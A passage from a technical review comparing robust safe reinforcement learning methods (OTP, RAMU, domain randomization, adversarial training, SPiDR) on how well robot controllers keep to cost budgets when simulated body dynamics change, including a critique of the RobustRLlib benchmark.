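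Plain controllers stayed within the budget in only about half of the cases. That figure depends on the test ranges as well as the algorithm, because every altered body counts equally, whether its torso is 0.10 or close to the normal 0.30. Narrower ranges would probably have raised all the safe rates.

The ranges also affect the reward column. OTP earned 6 per cent more than plain training on average because the plain controllers perform badly on some bodies, but it usually earned less on the standard robot. If the deployed robot were almost identical to the simulated one, plain training would probably earn more.

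### What randomization achieves

Well-chosen randomization raised the safe rate by 25 percentage points over plain training, about 70 per cent of OTP's 36-point gain. It reduced cost by only 28 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for OTP.

The cost figures exaggerate the difference in safety, because relative cost also improves when a controller lowers a cost that was already within the budget, for example from 60 to 20 with a budget of 100. Domain randomization does not train a controller to lower its cost further once the average cost is within the budget, and the method's relative reward of 1.14 is the highest in the table.

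When domain randomization varied a different parameter from the one that changed in testing, it gained only 4 points, and its average cost was slightly higher than that of plain training. On the cartpole, it violated the constraint in more test cases than plain training did. Training with poles of different masses evidently did not prepare those controllers for poles of different lengths.

RAMU and OTP had no information about which part of the robot would change. RAMU with plain averaging still came within 2 points of well-chosen randomization, while collecting all its data on the standard robot. On these tasks, a designer who could not guess which parameter to randomize would have lost little safety by randomly altering recorded steps, as RAMU does.

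### How much caution adds to averaging

The two versions of RAMU provide the cleanest evidence on whether training should emphasize bad outcomes. Both apply the same kind of random changes to the recorded next states. One version averages the resulting estimates equally, while the other uses the Wang transform to give the bad ones more weight.

Plain averaging over altered steps raised the safe rate from 51 to 74 per cent, and the Wang transform, which weights the bad steps more heavily, raised it to 80. Averaging therefore accounted for about four fifths of RAMU's gain in safe rate, and the weighting for the rest. The weighting also accounted for a third of the reduction in cost. It did not lower the average reward, which was 1.08 with the Wang transform and 1.05 without it.

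Plain averaging probably helps so much because future cost often rises steeply on one side of a limit and stays flat on the other. Random changes then raise the average cost even though they are as likely to shorten a movement as to lengthen it. Suppose a joint moves from 1.00 to 1.10 and ends exactly at its limit. The estimated future cost is 0 up to the limit and rises by 1 for every 0.001 beyond it. RAMU changes the movement by up to 20 per cent, which spreads the joint angle evenly between 1.08 and 1.12. With many samples, the average cost estimate is 5, although the estimate at the recorded angle is 0. The Wang transform raises the average to about 10. Both plain averaging and the Wang transform therefore discourage the policy from stopping right at the limit.

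The 6-point difference between the two versions is uncertain, and Queeney and Benosman did not report a significance test for it. Each method has 25 trained policies, five for each of five tasks. If every task has the same number of test bodies, a single policy that fails on all of them lowers the safe rate by 4 points, so one or two unlucky training runs could produce the gap.

OTP's safe rate is 7 points higher than RAMU's. Queeney and colleagues found the difference statistically significant and attribute it to OTP's stronger form of robustness. But OTP also searches for harmful changes, whereas RAMU draws its changes at random. A version of RAMU that took the maximum of its five estimates would separate the effect of using the worst case from that of the search, but neither paper includes one.

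The 11-point gap between OTP and well-chosen randomization is even harder to interpret, because any of three differences could be responsible. OTP takes the worst case instead of the average, alters every coordinate instead of one physical parameter, and alters single steps instead of whole episodes.

### The level of caution

Each robust method has a setting that trades reward for safety, and the researchers chose its value by hand, so the table compares particular settings as well as methods. For example, raising the action adversary's share of the actions from 5 to 10 per cent increased the safe rate by 6 points, as much as changing from averaging to risk weighting did in RAMU. It also lowered the relative reward from 1.05 to 0.95, the only value below that of plain training.

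The range of changes used to train RAMU may also have affected its rank. A wider range would have prepared its policies for dynamics further from the standard robot's. At 30 or 40 per cent, RAMU might have matched OTP's safe rate, though perhaps at a lower reward.

Comparing methods with similar reward removes some of this ambiguity. RAMU with plain averaging, the 5 per cent adversary and OTP all earned 1.05 or 1.06 times the reward of plain training, with safe rates of 74, 82 and 87 per cent respectively. The two worst-case methods, the adversary and OTP, were therefore safer than the averaging method.

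Domain randomization can't be included in this comparison because its reward was much higher. A designer could give up some of that reward by training with a budget below 100, which might raise the safe rate. Stricter budgets were not enough on the race car of As and colleagues, but they might be if the designer has randomized the right parameter.

The range of randomization could also matter. If half of the test bodies lie inside the training range, the randomized controllers were safe on at least 52 per cent of the others, because even a perfect record inside the range contributes only 50 of the 76 points. Queeney and colleagues note that in the two running tasks these controllers did not reliably stay within the budget on bodies outside the range. Training on the full range might therefore close part of the gap to OTP, but the designer would have to know the limits of the test in advance,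 and the harder bodies in that range could reduce reward.

### Where the ranking reverses

The overall ranking does not hold for every robot. The action adversary was very safe on both quadruped tasks, while OTP was safer on the other three tasks. A designer of a four-legged robot might therefore prefer the adversary if training takes place in a simulator.

OTP met the budget more reliably than RAMU on four of the five tasks. RAMU was at least as safe as both versions of domain randomization on four of the five, but on the remaining task randomization had the higher safe rate. Each exception is weak evidence because it rests on five policies per method, but together they make it risky to choose a method for a new robot from the average alone.

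The statistical tests support the broad ranking better than its fine details. Queeney and colleagues compared OTP with six alternatives on three measures and found significant differences in 13 of the 18 comparisons. If all the methods performed equally well, chance alone would produce about one. OTP did not differ significantly from the 10 per cent adversary in safe rate or cost, so the adversary's one-point lead could be due to chance.

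### A different way to enforce the budget

All these results use CRPO. To check whether OTP's advantage depends on it, the researchers repeated plain training and OTP with a slowly changing Lagrange multiplier instead. The table also gives the share of training time in which the policies met the budget on the standard robot.

| Algorithm | Training | Within budget during training | Safe rate on altered bodies | Relative reward | Relative cost |
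|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Plain | 97% | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CRPO | OTP | 98% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Multiplier | Plain | 85% | 62% | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Multiplier | OTP | 91% | 92% | 1.05 | 0.25 |

OTP's lead over plain training shrank from 36 to 30 points but remained large. More surprisingly, plain training gained 11 points from the change of algorithm alone, nearly twice the difference between RAMU's two weightings. Much of this gain may come from the walking quadruped, the only task where the researchers found a meaningful difference between the two algorithms. If the safe rates on the other tasks stayed the same, the quadruped's must have risen by about 55 points to produce the average gain.

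They suspect that the extra safety may result from less safe training. A slow multiplier allows more violations while the policy is learning, which could give the cost critic more examples of dangerous states. CRPO responds to a violation immediately, so its critic gets fewer of these examples. If this is right, the data a cost critic learns from may matter almost as much as how it combines estimates.

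The domain randomization runs did not use a multiplier, so their 76 per cent should be compared with plain training's 51 per cent, not with the 62 per cent.

### RobustRLlib

The papers on RAMU and OTP share a first author, and each tests that author's own method. They are also not independent replications, since they report identical results for the five methods that appear in both. The second paper almost certainly reused the first paper's runs.

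RobustRLlib, a benchmark from another group (Chen and colleagues), could provide a check. It contains 17 robust methods, and its large evaluation covers 273 altered settings. However, that evaluation excludes RAMU and SPiDR, its only two robust methods with a cost budget, which Chen and colleagues tested on two separate robot tasks.

The large evaluation measures return on a scale where 0 roughly corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert or well-trained one. Its main part covers 14 robust and six standard methods in 220 settings, divided into four levels of severity. For the simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent and the most severe by 40 per cent. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe, where both groups scored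 markedly lower.

Some of that decline is probably due to the training ranges. On these robots, domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by at most 10 per cent in training, so three of the four test levels lay outside its range. When the test changed the dynamics, domain randomization was still the strongest of the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator.

The decline is in return, and the large evaluation does not show whether cost rises in the same way. Evidence on cost comes from the smaller studies. Mankowitz and colleagues found that excess cost grew with the size of the change in dynamics in many of their settings, and domain randomization exceeded its budget outside its training range in the two running tasks described above.

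In the same evaluation, the measured improvement depended strongly on the baseline. Three of the methods that learn from fixed datasets use a generative model to predict future states. They scored 9.8 points above the average of all six standard methods but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they were built on, so most of their apparent advantage came from that algorithm.

### The drawer test

The choice of baseline is a serious problem in the only RobustRLlib test with reported costs. A simulated Franka robot arm must pull open a drawer while keeping a cost related to its joint limits below 20 per episode. Chen and colleagues tested 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as a cabinet 40 per cent heavier than normal or a longer delay before each action. They trained three policies per method and ran 128 episodes in each condition.

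SPiDR opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes and stayed within the cost budget in 84 per cent. Domain randomization opened it equally often but exceeded the budget in every episode. However, the randomized controllers were trained without a budget, so nothing discouraged them from approaching the joint limits. The other two comparison methods, ordinary PPO and a version trained against misleading observations, had no budget either. Because the test included neither a plain constrained controller nor constrained domain randomization, it can't separate the effect of SPiDR's penalty from the effect of having a budget at all.

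The 84 per cent is also hard to compare with the safe rates from the Real-World suite, which are based on whether a policy's average cost over ten episodes is within the budget. The drawer test checks each episode separately. Suppose a policy's cost is 10 in 84 per cent of episodes and 60 in the rest. Its average cost is 18, which is within a budget of 20, although 16 per cent of its episodes exceed that budget.

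The second task used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and counted an episode as safe if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two methods with the highest return under other changes kept the robot up in only about a quarter of these episodes. The researchers conclude that only the two budgeted methods, and SPiDR in particular, kept both performance and safety high on both tasks. The results support measuring safety separately from return, although the humanoid task measured survival rather than cost.

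Differences in implementation make it difficult to rank RAMU against SPiDR. RAMU originally learned from a replay buffer, and Chen and colleagues adapted it to PPO, which learns from recent episodes. They trained RAMU only in the nominal simulator, whereas SPiDR trained with randomized physics and kept its original method for enforcing the budget. RAMU was at a similar disadvantage in the Go1 robot trials.

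Both methods also used a discount factor of 0.9 for cost, compared with 0.99 in the Real-World tasks. The cost critic therefore gives a violation ten steps ahead 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, instead of 90 per cent. A poor result might reflect this difference more than the method's treatment of uncertainty.

RobustRLlib is not entirely independent of SPiDR either, because Laixi Shi co-wrote both papers. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but a test by a group with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

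### Other tests of cost under changed dynamics

Two further studies from 2026 measure safety after the dynamics change, though neither repeats the comparison between worst-case training and domain randomization. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost reached at any point instead of the total cost. It trains a controller on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with disturbances of size 2.0 and tests it with disturbances of size 1.5. The controller stayed within its cost limit and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. Because the test disturbances were smaller than the training ones, this was an easier test than the Real-World tasks, where many of the altered bodies lay outside the training range.

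*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem in diabetes treatment rather than robotics, with patients whose bodies respond differently from those in training. It leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a shield that predicts the effects of actions and intervenes when they look unsafe. The shield improved clinical safety measures for these patients. According to the paper, earlier work on domain randomization and adversarial training mainly measured reward and largely left unexplored whether safety constraints still hold when the dynamics change.
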